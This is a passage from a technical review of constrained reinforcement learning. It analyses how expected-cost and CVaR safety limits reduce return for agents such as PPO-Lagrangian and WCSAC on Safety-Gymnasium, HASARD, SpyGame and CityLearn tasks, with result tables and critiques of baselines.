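| Hopper | 2,337 | 962 | 1,682 | 28% |
| Swimmer | 120 | 65 (over budget) | 116 | 3% |

On HalfCheetah, several quite different algorithms returned between 2,900 and 3,030, which suggests that they are close to the most the speed limit allows. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian lost 59% of PPO's return and PPO-SDLA only 28%, so more than half of PPO-Lagrangian's loss was avoidable. The difference is even larger on Swimmer, where PPO-SDLA returned 116 and the next-best PPO-based method within the budget returned 38, although PPO-SDLA's results varied widely across its five runs (standard deviation 58).

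The size of the loss also depends on which unconstrained agent is used for comparison. SAC, another standard algorithm, returned 11,489 on HalfCheetah without a constraint. Compared with SAC, PPO-SDLA's loss is 74% instead of 56%.

Agents that leave their cost budget unused on HalfCheetah give up little return. FOCOPS returned 2,965 with a cost of 2.4. An agent that used unconstrained SAC in one episode out of 43 and the FOCOPS policy in the rest would have an average cost of 25 and a return of about 3,160, which is 4% more than PPO-SDLA's. Few designers would want an agent that speeds through one whole episode in 43, but an expected-cost constraint permits it. A CVaR limit of 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$ would rule this agent out, since its CVaR is above 220.

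### Comparison with human players

Human play can also show that a loss was avoidable. HASARD is a benchmark of six tasks, each with three levels, in which the agent sees only first-person camera images. The budget is 5 for three of the tasks and 50 for the others. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, PPO-SDLA met the budget in all 18 settings. It earned more than the average human player in six of them, and in four of those six it also had a lower cost.

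The clearest win on both return and cost was the first level of Armament Burden, where PPO-SDLA earned 19.46 with a cost of 12.8, against 18.60 and 42.8 for humans. Unconstrained PPO earned only 9.68 there, with a cost of 109. Dividing by PPO's return, as the Safety Gym scores do, would give PPO-SDLA a score of 2, which would wrongly imply that the constraint doubled the achievable return. PPO fell far short of the best unconstrained return, so a loss measured against PPO can be too small, or even negative.

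Humans earned more in the other 12 settings. On the third level of Detonator's Dilemma, where the budget is 5, unconstrained PPO earned 49.36, humans earned 37.10 with a cost of 4.1, and PPO-SDLA earned 20.82 with a cost of 3.9. PPO-SDLA therefore lost 58% of PPO's return, although humans met the budget with a loss of 25%. The human figures are averages over only ten episodes.

### How return changes with the budget

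Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off between return and cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They first trained PPO agents with the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, using ten runs of 35 million steps per value. Plotting average return against average cost gives a curve for each task, and the slope of the curve is the return gained per additional unsafe step.

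These curves differ in shape. On PointCircle1, return falls steeply once cost drops below about 20, but above that a larger budget adds little. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The best possible return is a concave function of an expected-cost budget, so its curve can't become steeper as the budget grows. The Hopper agents must therefore have fallen short of the best return somewhere in the middle of the cost range, unless the second steepening comes from noise or from Spoor and colleagues' smoothing.

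Their curves depend on the algorithm as well as the task. In a preliminary test on PointCircle1, replacing PPO with SAC changed the shape of the curve and made the trade-off less favourable.

They then trained agents at two budgets per task and let training adjust $\lambda$. The table shows the results for the standard gradient update, with average cost in brackets.

| Task | Budgets | Return at the smaller budget | Return at the larger budget | Change when the budget shrinks |
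|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10, 25 | 6.62 (9.1) | 22.83 (25.5) | −71% |
| PointButton1 | 10, 25 | 0.47 (7.8) | 5.59 (26.7) | −92% |
| PointPush1 | 10, 25 | 0.59 (8.9) | 4.38 (25.4) | −87% |
| PointCircle1 | 10, 25 | 42.43 (9.6) | 41.80 (19.9) | +2% |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,683 (358) | 0% |
| Walker2d | 25, 400 | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,400 (382) | −8% |
| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,940 (315) | −7% |
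| Ant | 25, 400 | 3,387 (27.8) | 2,727 (323) | +24% |

On three of the four navigation tasks, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 removed most of the return. This matters for CVaR experiments because a CVaR limit acts like an expected-cost limit with a smaller budget. If a CVaR limit of 25 forces the mean cost down to about 10, an agent on PointGoal1 could lose 70% of its return even if nothing is wrong with how it handles risk.

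The constraint doesn't require all of that loss, though, because alternating between a policy trained at a larger budget and staying parked would meet the smaller budget with a higher return. On PointGoal1, an agent that ran the larger-budget policy in 39% of episodes and stayed parked in the rest would have an average cost of 10 and a return of 8.95, compared with 6.62 for the agent trained at a budget of 10. The same mixture would return 2.09 on PointButton1 and 1.73 on PointPush1, compared with 0.47 and 0.59 for the agents trained at the smaller budget.

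The velocity results, by contrast, understate the return lost to a smaller budget, because agents with the larger budget performed below their optimum. Ant's return was higher at a budget of 25 than at 400. The policy trained at 25 had a cost of 28, which also satisfies the limit of 400, so the agent trained at 400 fell at least 660 short of its optimal return. On HalfCheetah, the standard update lost only 7% of its return when the budget shrank, largely because its return at 400 was already low. A fixed multiplier had a return of 4,089 at 400, and the best agent at 25 had a return of 2,965, which makes the loss 27%. The fixed-multiplier result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of almost 2,000 across runs.

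No method of setting $\lambda$ was best for every task and budget. Spoor and colleagues compared the standard update with a PID update, which also responds to the current violation, and with the fixed value that their curves suggested for each budget. Among methods that met the limit, the standard update did best in seven of the 16 combinations of task and budget, PID in six and the fixed value in two. In the remaining combination, PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, all three exceeded the limit.

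The fixed value wasn't a reliable upper bound for the other two. On PointCircle1, the value chosen for a budget of 25 gave a cost of only 4.75. On Ant with the same budget, the average return was −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one run must have failed badly.

PID exceeded the limit in seven combinations, sometimes by a lot. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 10, it returned 22.34, more than three times the standard update's return, but its cost was 27.5. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID configuration, with very small gains and no term for the rate of change. Slow adjustment may explain these violations, so the results are weak evidence about PID updates in general.

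Individual runs can also exceed a cost limit that the average meets. On HalfCheetah at a budget of 25, PID's average cost was 16.8, with a standard deviation of 28.3 across runs. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. They also recommend testing every method at several budgets, and suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also varied $d$ on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and reported that their method learned policies within the limit over a range of budgets. They plotted the returns but did not give numerical values.

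Their paper also has a parameter called $\alpha$, but it isn't a risk level. Their method limits average cost and adds a penalty that depends on $x$, the estimated excess over the budget. Above the budget, the penalty is proportional to $x$. Below it, the penalty becomes a bonus,

$$\alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1), \qquad x < 0,$$

which levels off at $-\alpha$, so $\alpha$ caps how much the agent can gain by staying further inside the limit. A larger value makes the agent more cautious, whereas a larger risk level makes it less so. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, lowering this $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the return but led to frequent violations.

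*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to 0 for all its baseline algorithms on level 2 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Since costs are never negative, an average of 0 means that the agent takes an unsafe step with probability 0, so the expected-cost, CVaR and state-wise constraints are equivalent. If the budget is too large for any policy to exceed, the expected-cost and CVaR constraints have no effect. A CVaR constraint can therefore lose more return than an expected-cost constraint only at budgets between these extremes, and an experiment at $d = 25$ measures the difference at only one budget.

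### Why agents alternate between timid and unsafe behaviour

Some of the avoidable loss of return comes from swings in the multiplier $\lambda$. Yu and colleagues explain these swings by holding the policy fixed and solving for $\lambda$ exactly. The solution is 0 if the policy's mean cost is below $d$ and the largest allowed value if it is above. Gradient updates move $\lambda$ in the same directions in small steps, but the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

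The result is the overshoot that Stooke and colleagues describe. While $\lambda$ is low, the agent learns to cut through hazards, and after $\lambda$ peaks, it avoids them more than it needs to until $\lambda$ falls.

The timid phase can last much longer than the unsafe one. The standard update changes $\lambda$ in proportion to the gap between cost and budget. With a budget of 25, a cost of 100 is 75 over the limit, but an agent with zero cost is only 25 under it, so undoing that one increase in $\lambda$ takes at least three updates. With a budget of 10, it takes at least nine. Swings should therefore reduce return more at small budgets, which may be one reason the navigation agents did so badly at 10. Spoor and colleagues didn't test this separately.

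Averaging results over training can hide large swings in an agent's policy. Suppose an agent alternates between a policy with a cost of 45 and a return of 24, and one with a cost of 5 and a return of 6. Its average cost is 25 and its average return is 15, which looks acceptable at a budget of 25. But when training stops, the deployed agent has only one of these policies. The first exceeds the budget, and the second earns much less return than the budget allows. Spoor and colleagues' figures average over the last 5% of training, or 1.75 million steps, so they could include both kinds of policy.

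Better updates can reduce the swings without lowering return. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on Ant, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget at 38.7% of the points logged during training, compared with 6.7% for PPO-SDLA, and their final returns were almost identical. On Walker2d, PPO-SDLA reduced the share from 41.7% to 13.0% and had a slightly higher final return.

Their HASARD results are also more favourable to PID than Spoor and colleagues' tests. PPO with a PID update had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian in all 18 settings and a lower cost in 16 of them. On the third level of Precipice Plunge, its return was 54, against 24 for PPO-Lagrangian. Its cost was also higher there, at 49.6 against 35.0, but still within the budget of 50, so PPO-Lagrangian had left part of its budget unused. Most of these baseline results average only three runs.

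*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the target as well as the multiplier's response. The update starts with a temporary budget equal to the agent's current cost and lowers it smoothly to $d$, so that a large early violation doesn't drive $\lambda$ up too far. It also estimates and corrects for drift in the cost that comes from sources other than the penalty, such as noise and changes in the policy.

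On RacecarGoal, a navigation task with a car-like robot, PPO exceeded the limit for 80.9% of training with the standard update, 72.3% with PID and 47.1% with the new update. The effect on final return was less consistent. On Swimmer, replacing PID with the new update raised TRPO's return from 28.7 to 36.3 but lowered PPO's from 30.1 to 29.4. Violations fell by about half or more in both cases.

### Agents that receive the budget as an input

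Most agents learn a policy for one budget and must retrain if that budget changes. An agent that receives the budget as an input could learn to act under a range of budgets at once. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks that receive the remaining budget at every step. The networks learn by imitating a teacher's recorded episodes. On a new task, their weights stay fixed and they adapt only through the history so far.

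Kwon and colleagues trained networks on two sets of records, one in which every episode started with the largest budget and one in which the starting budget varied. They then tested the networks on unfamiliar tasks with varying budgets. In PointGoal and CarGoal, versions of the navigation task in which the robot can't sense goals or hazards until it reaches them, the networks trained on varied budgets earned nearly twice the return. In PointGoal they also incurred more cost, so some of the gain may come from using more of the budget. The evidence is clearer in DarkRoom, a grid world with a hidden goal, where training on varied budgets raised the return and lowered the cost.

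Kwon and colleagues average their results over all test budgets, so they don't show how much return an agent earns at each one. They cite 2023 work by Yao and colleagues, who trained a single policy conditioned on the cost threshold for a known task. Such an agent could in principle trace the whole curve of return against budget after one training run, whereas Spoor and colleagues needed 25 multipliers and ten runs for each.

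An agent that is given the budget can still exceed it. CDT, an older network that also takes the budget as an input, returned 285 on HalfCheetah, compared with 207 for Kwon and colleagues' basic network. But CDT exceeded its budget by an average of 20.2 per episode, compared with 2.5 for the basic network.

Kwon and colleagues also built a version that predicts the cost of each action and penalises it with a multiplier, which they adjust between test episodes. On Ant, this version exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes instead of 36%, and its return was 18% lower. Its average excess cost was still about 2.2 per episode, because its violations averaged about 12 above the budget instead of 6. With the multiplier held at zero, the same network exceeded the budget in 21% of episodes, with an average excess of only 1.56, so the multiplier made violations slightly rarer but considerably larger.

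## Experiments that change the risk level of one algorithm

Experiments that train one algorithm at several risk levels, on the same task and budget, give the most direct evidence of how much risk aversion reduces return, because the differences can't come from one algorithm being better than another. The measured losses range from about 3% to more than half of the return. In some cases the less risk-averse agent already met the stricter limit, so meeting it did not require any loss.

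### How WCSAC works

Most of these experiments use WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It extends SAC (soft actor-critic), in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and others, the critics, predict how much reward will follow. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for randomness in its actions, which keeps it exploring. SAC stores past steps in a replay buffer and can learn from each one many times.

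WCSAC adds a safety cost. Training repeats five steps:

1. The robot acts, and the buffer stores the observation, the action, the reward, the safety cost and the next observation.
2. The critics learn from a random sample of stored steps. The cost critic predicts a distribution of future cost. Its target for each stored step is the cost of that step plus its own discounted prediction for the next one.
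3. WCSAC calculates the CVaR of that distribution at the chosen $\alpha$.
4. The actor shifts towards actions with a high value of predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted CVaR, plus the bonus for randomness.
5. WCSAC updates the multiplier $\lambda$ by the usual rule, with the predicted CVaR, averaged over the sample, as the measured cost.

At $\alpha = 1$, the algorithm becomes SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains expected cost. Lowering $\alpha$ changes only the third step. Suppose a Gaussian critic predicts a mean cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 10, and the budget is 25. The CVaR estimate is then 12.0 at $\alpha = 0.9$, 18.0 at 0.5 and 27.6 at 0.1, so it exceeds the budget and raises $\lambda$ only at $\alpha = 0.1$.

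The critic estimates the cost that follows a single stored step, discounting later costs by 1% per step. In their journal version, Yang and colleagues convert the budget to the same scale by assuming that cost builds up evenly over the episode. For a 1,000-step episode, the converted budget is a tenth of $d$, so 25 becomes 2.5.

This conversion works for the mean but not for the spread. Independent variations in cost partly cancel out over a whole episode, but much less over the roughly 100 steps that the critic effectively covers. If unsafe steps occurred independently of one another, the margin for spread, relative to the budget, would be 2.2 times as large as under a CVaR limit on the whole episode. With a standard deviation of 5 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent would have to keep its mean cost near 5 instead of 16. In a 400-step episode, the margin would be about 1.4 times as large.

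The error can also make the limit too loose. If costs differ between episodes mainly because of the layout, and the robot can see the layout, the critic predicts a fairly narrow range of costs for each episode and adds little margin, even though costs differ greatly between episodes. The limit that WCSAC enforces in training can therefore be stricter or looser than the one researchers test afterwards.

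### StaticEnv at three risk levels

The 2021 paper tested WCSAC on StaticEnv, a simple Safety Gym task with a fixed hazard and a fixed goal, where only the robot's starting position is random. The reward includes a penalty of 0.2 per step to encourage the robot to reach the goal quickly. The budget was 15. Yang and colleagues trained each agent three times, for 3 million steps, and tested it on 300 episodes in total.

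| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 | Unused budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 0.97 | 21.7 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 56.5 | – |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.7 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.56 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 10.4 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.19 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | −0.43 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 0.7 |

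WCSAC's return fell at each stricter risk level, from 0.56 to −0.43 overall, a drop equal to the time penalty for about five extra steps. Expressing the drop as a percentage would exaggerate it because the return's zero point is arbitrary. A random policy scored −20.10 and unconstrained SAC scored 0.97, so even the most cautious WCSAC agent fell short of SAC by less than 7% of that range.

The agents at 0.9 and 0.5 used only 4.6 and 3.6 of their budgets of 15 on the measures that constrained them. In this case, the unused budget meant lost return. The stricter agent's constraint did not require its low return of 0.19, because the policy of the agent at 0.9 also met that constraint, with a CVaR of 8.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and had a return of 0.56.

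An even higher return was possible at $\alpha = 0.5$. Any policy with a mean cost of at most $\alpha d$, here 7.5, meets the limit. An agent that ran unconstrained SAC in 19% of episodes and the $\alpha = 0.9$ policy in the rest would have a mean cost of 7.5 and a return of 0.64.

Chow and colleagues had noticed the same slack in earlier CVaR experiments, including their own. They attributed it to training that converges to a local optimum, and pointed out that combining the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one would use up the slack and perform better.

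At $\alpha = 0.1$, the constraint may explain more of the loss in return. Both of the less risk-averse WCSAC agents exceeded that limit, averaging 31.4 and 17.9 over their worst tenth of episodes, while the agent trained for it stayed just under it.

The SAC-Lagrangian result shows how much factors other than the risk level affect these returns. SAC-Lagrangian has the loosest of the four constraints, yet it earned less than WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.9$. Their constraints are also almost the same, because any policy with a mean cost of 13.5 meets the limit of 15 at $\alpha = 0.9$. Such a small difference can't explain why one agent had a mean cost of 14.3 and the other 4.2. Chance differences between three training runs might explain it, or WCSAC's variance estimate may have changed how the agent learned.

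The measured loss in return therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Return at $\alpha = 0.5$ was 0.37 lower than with WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.9$, but only 0.08 lower than with SAC-Lagrangian. A researcher could report either difference as the return lost to risk aversion.

The benefit to the tail is much clearer. SAC-Lagrangian had a lower mean cost than unconstrained SAC, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8 unsafe steps, compared with 56.5 for SAC, and accounted for 99% of its total cost. WCSAC reduced that average to 31.4 even at $\alpha = 0.9$. The robots' paths fit these results. Robots trained with SAC drove straight to the goal, those trained with SAC-Lagrangian or with WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.9$ still took some risk to save time, and those trained with WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.1$ kept away from the hazard. *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional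 Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar progression for a later version of WCSAC.

Some later researchers have treated $\alpha$ as a setting to tune for performance. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compares its method with WCSAC on StaticEnv only at $\alpha = 0.9$, because this level had performed best. Such a comparison gives little information about the return lost at stricter levels.

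### Gaussian and quantile critics

The journal version used ten training runs per agent and added two harder tasks, PointGoal1 and CarButton1. It also compared the Gaussian cost critic with the quantile one. In this table, the number in brackets is the agent's cost on the measure used to constrain it, which is the mean at $\alpha = 1$ and the average of the worst half at $\alpha = 0.5$. For unconstrained SAC, it is the mean cost.

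| Agent | StaticEnv, $d = 8$ | PointGoal1, $d = 25$ | CarButton1, $d = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 0.87 (18.5) | 28.85 (62.8) | 21.36 (201.1) |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.46 (7.8) | 15.46 (23.4) | 1.40 (24.0) |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.40 (7.2) | 9.23 (22.6) | 0.64 (20.1) |
| Gaussian, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.75 (8.0) | 23.08 (40.4) | 11.45 (65.0) |
| Gaussian, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.66 (7.3) | 19.50 (38.3) | 7.06 (63.0) |

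With the quantile critic, both agents stayed within their limits on all three tasks. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 cut the return by 40% on PointGoal1 and 54% on CarButton1. This is the cleanest comparison available because the baseline differs only in $\alpha$ and stayed within its own limit.

Even so, the stricter limit probably didn't require most of the 40% loss in return. On PointGoal1, the quantile agent at $\alpha = 0.5$ had very similar costs from one episode to the next. Its worst half averaged 22.6 and its better half 19.0, compared with 28.7 and 18.1 for the risk-neutral agent. With so little spread, it could have met the limit with a mean cost of about 23.2, almost the same as the risk-neutral agent's 23.4. Having to take fewer unsafe steps therefore explains little of the loss. Either making episodes this similar lowers return substantially, or training fell short of the best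 policy.

The small spread is surprising because PointGoal1 has a new layout in every episode. McCarthy and colleagues trained WCSAC agents on a version of this task at the same risk level, and those agents averaged 8.7 unsafe steps in their worst half of episodes and 1.3 in the rest.

On CarButton1, the risk-neutral quantile agent already earned 93% less than unconstrained SAC. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 removed another 0.76, or less than 4% of SAC's return, so risk aversion accounted for little of the loss. Both quantile agents also earned much less than was possible. An agent that ran the risk-neutral Gaussian policy in 38% of episodes and stayed parked in the rest would have a mean cost of 25 and a return of about 4.4. Running it in 19% of episodes would meet the CVaR limit at $\alpha = 0.5$ with a return of about 2.2. Each return is more than three times what the corresponding quantile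 agent earned. These estimates assume that a parked robot incurs no cost, though moving obstacles might sometimes hit it.

The Gaussian agents got higher returns on the two harder tasks, but they exceeded their limits by 53% to 160%. Both agents compared on PointGoal1 exceeded their limits, so the drop in return from 23.08 to 19.50 doesn't measure how much a CVaR constraint reduces return.

A Gaussian critic can underestimate a long tail, but here it must have underestimated the mean as well, because violations also occurred at $\alpha = 1$, where the variance has no effect on the constraint. Yang and colleagues found that $\lambda$ quickly settled at a small value in these runs, apparently because the critic's estimate was within the cost limit when the real cost was not. Keswani and colleagues criticize WCSAC more generally because its multiplier follows the critic's estimate instead of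 the real cost, so a low estimate leaves the penalty too weak.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, trace one source of such errors to how critics learn. A one-step target relies on the critic's own prediction for everything after that step, so a mistake about one step spreads to the predictions for earlier steps. They found that the resulting bias can make a policy too cautious or too risky. Their algorithm blends targets that use the recorded costs of many steps, which reduces the bias but makes the targets noisier.

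On StaticEnv, where all four WCSAC agents met or came close to meeting their limits, the critic affected return more than the risk level did. At $\alpha = 1$, the Gaussian agent earned 0.75 and the quantile agent 0.46, with nearly equal mean costs. Halving $\alpha$ reduced return by only 0.09 with the Gaussian critic and 0.06 with the quantile critic.

### The SpyGame sweep

Two or three risk levels are too few to show how return varies with $\alpha$, so the journal study also includes a sweep of $\alpha$ in two versions of SpyGame, the toy problem in which a spy chooses how boldly to carry out each mission. The first is the 100-mission version described earlier, whose total cost is nearly Gaussian. In the second, the agency retires a spy after five missions unless the average reward has exceeded 0.15 per mission, so the total cost has two peaks, one for early retirements and one for full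 careers. Yang and colleagues set the budget at 25 for the first version and 15 for the second, trained five agents at each risk level, and then ran the final policies for 10,000 episodes.

In the first version, both critics kept the agent within its limit at every risk level. But as $\alpha$ fell, the agents left more of the budget unused, their returns fell and their results varied more between training runs. At low $\alpha$, the Gaussian agent was more cautious than the other, even though its assumption about the distribution was almost exactly right. A wrong distribution shape therefore can't explain the unused budget.

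In this game, even a little slack in the CVaR constraint lowers the return considerably. With constant boldness, tightening $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the best return by about 1.4. Leaving 1.3 of the 25 allowed units of CVaR unused lowers the return by about another 1.4. An agent that reached a CVaR of 20 at $\alpha = 0.1$ would earn 44.9 when 50.2 was possible, so over-conservatism would account for nearly four-fifths of its total loss compared with the risk-neutral optimum.

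In the version with two peaks, the quantile agent was again safe at every risk level, and also became more pessimistic as $\alpha$ fell. The Gaussian agent met its limit only when $\alpha$ was about 0.7 or higher. Below that, its violations grew as $\alpha$ fell, even though lowering $\alpha$ is meant to make the agent safer.

Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile critics estimate the mean of a distribution more accurately than its other features, such as its spread. That would explain why the quantile agents came close to their limits near $\alpha = 1$ but were further from them at lower values of $\alpha$. Discounting is less likely to be the main cause here than in Safety Gym, because SpyGame episodes are a tenth as long.

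### Shorter episodes and building control

McCarthy and colleagues compared SAC-Lagrangian with WCSAC on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, using ten training runs per agent. They shortened the episodes to 400 steps, made each simulation step longer to speed up training, and set the budget to 10. Their WCSAC also estimates CVaR differently, keeping the threshold $\nu$ in the CVaR formula fixed while the agent learns and using a separate outer procedure to search for the best $\nu$.

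| Task | Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
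| PointButton1 | WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |

Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.5$ lost 4% of the return on PointGoal1 and 3% on PointButton1. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it lost 9% and 31%, respectively. But SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its cost budget by 55% on PointGoal1 and 97% on PointButton1, so part of the measured loss comes from staying within a budget at all. On PointGoal1, an agent that alternated between the SAC-Lagrangian and $\alpha = 0.5$ policies to reach a mean cost of exactly 10 would have a return of 34.4. Compared with that return, the loss at $\alpha = 0.5$ is less than 2%.

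SAC-Lagrangian also exceeded its budget on PointGoal1 in two other studies. In the journal study, where it is the Gaussian agent at $\alpha = 1$, it exceeded the budget by 62%. Tetteh and Fleming's version had a mean cost of 48 with a budget of 25, an excess of 92%. In all three studies, this standard risk-neutral baseline probably had a higher return than it would have had within its budget.

WCSAC also slightly exceeded three of its four limits in the table. On PointGoal1 at $\alpha = 0.25$, for example, its CVaR was 10.6. It might have lost a little more return at these settings if it had met the limits.

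Even the number of cost critics changed the measured loss of return from risk aversion. McCarthy and colleagues trained WCSAC on PointButton1 with different numbers of cost critics, mostly with four training runs per setting. The number in brackets is the CVaR at the agent's own risk level, and it should be at most 10.

| Cost critics | Return at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Return at $\alpha = 0.25$ | Change |
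|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 (15.5) | 11.8 (16.4) | −14% |
| 3 | 13.8 (10.8) | 6.6 (7.7) | −52% |
| 5 | 14.2 (11.9) | 10.1 (11.4) | −29% |
| 8 | 14.1 (16.0) | 6.7 (12.0) | −52% |

The task, the budget and the two risk levels are the same in every row, so the best achievable returns are too. The loss still ranges from 14% to 52%, with no steady trend. Differences in compliance explain some of the range, since the agent with two critics exceeded its limit by 64% and the agent with three had budget left over. But of the agents with five and eight critics, one earned 10.1 and the other 6.7, although their CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ was almost the same.

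The largest loss was in CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent controls a building's temperature and battery. The return is negative and measures the building's demand on the electricity grid. The safety cost measures how far the indoor temperature strays from its target, with a limit of 720 over a month of 720 steps. Random power cuts can last for hours, so a cautious agent should keep the battery charged.

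SAC-Lagrangian returned −605.9, and WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.05$ returned −1,417.6, a loss of 812. The risk-neutral SAC-Lagrangian again exceeded its own limit, with a mean cost of 772.6. A mixture of the two policies with a mean cost of 720 would return about −892, and WCSAC's loss relative to that mixture is 526. At least 118 of that 526 was avoidable, because McCarthy and colleagues' own algorithm returned −1,299.3 within the same CVaR limit.

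WCSAC's risk constraint made little difference during the power cuts. WCSAC broke the temperature limit in 70% of outage steps, compared with 73% for SAC-Lagrangian, but left 66% of the building's energy demand unmet, compared with 61%. Most of its loss in return must have come from keeping the temperature steadier in normal hours. This lowers the CVaR of the monthly total but does little for the rare events that motivated the constraint.

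### Why PointGoal1 shows losses of both 4% and 40%

The journal study and the one by McCarthy and colleagues both tightened the constraint from $\alpha = 1$ to 0.5 on PointGoal1, with ten training runs each. Return fell by 40% in one study and 4% in the other, but their experiments differ in several ways.

| | Loss of 40% | Loss of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | 400 longer steps |
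| Budget | 25 | 10 |
| Budget as a share of steps | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| CVaR estimate | one quantile critic | five quantile critics, fixed $\nu$ |
| Baseline's mean cost | 23.4, within budget | 15.5, over budget |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ | 22.6 (90% of budget) | 8.7 (87% of budget) |

The baselines make the difference between the two studies' losses harder to explain, because a baseline that exceeds its budget should inflate the measured loss, but the study with that baseline found the smaller loss. If the journal study had used its own SAC-Lagrangian agent as the baseline, its loss would have been 60%. The budgets don't explain the difference either, because they allow the same share of unsafe steps, and both CVaR agents used about the same proportion of their limits.

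McCarthy and colleagues tested the CVaR estimate separately, with five training runs. On PointGoal1, WCSAC earned a return of 34.9 with the journal study's quantile method of estimating CVaR and 33.9 with the fixed-$\nu$ method. The returns were similar, but the quantile method's CVaR was 14.3, above the limit of 10, compared with 9.0 for the fixed-$\nu$ method. In the journal study, by contrast, the quantile method was safe but lowered the return.

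The version of the task is a more likely cause. On the 400-step task, WCSAC avoided 10.5 unsafe steps per episode and lost 1.3 of return in total, or about 0.12 for each step avoided. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments on the standard task, cutting the budget from 25 to 10 lowered return by about 1 for each unsafe step avoided. Avoiding hazards seems to have reduced return much less on the modified task, at least for the agents in these studies.

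Longer simulation steps could make good detours easier to learn. With the same discounting, a critic with a horizon of about 100 steps covers a quarter of a 400-step episode but only a tenth of a 1,000-step one. With fewer steps per episode, its estimates can include more of the benefit of going round a hazard. They are also less likely to exaggerate the margin for spread, and the factor calculated earlier for independent unsafe steps falls from 2.2 to 1.4.

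Nobody has tested this by running both versions of the task with the same code. Until someone does, neither 4% nor 40% is a reliable figure for how much a CVaR limit reduces return on PointGoal1.

### Other algorithms with an adjustable risk level

In some experiments, a stricter risk level barely reduced return. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces CoSHRL, in which a learned low-level agent travels between nearby points and a higher-level planner searches for a chain of waypoints to the goal. The planner adds up the predicted cost distributions along each candidate path and rejects any path whose CVaR exceeds the limit.

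The test maze has two hazards, where each step costs 0, 1 or 2 at random. With a limit of 10, lowering $\alpha$ had these effects:

| Risk level | Path length | Mean cost | CVaR at own level | Episodes over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47.83 | 7.90 | 8.47 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 48.58 | 6.68 | 9.20 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 48.60 | 6.47 | 12.11 | 7% |

Paths became less than 2% longer, but the agent at 0.1 exceeded its limit by about a fifth and might have needed a longer path to stay within it. The averages also include only trips that reached the goal.

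CoSHRL's planner applies $\alpha$ only when it checks a path, so a stricter risk level can't stop the low-level agent from learning to navigate. In WCSAC, the risk level influences all of training, including which parts of the map the robot explores. This difference may be why the loss was so small in CoSHRL. WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian almost never reached the goal even on an easier version of the same maze with fixed costs, so the tail of the cost distribution explains little of their difficulty with long routes.

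Stricter risk levels can even improve performance. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), lowering $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.1 raised a navigating robot's success rate and safety scores. At 0.1, the robot succeeded in 98.3% of simulated trials and 90% of real ones. According to the paper, a robot has to avoid danger reliably to finish a long route, so greater safety also raises the success rate. The agents with looser limits must have performed worse than those limits allowed.

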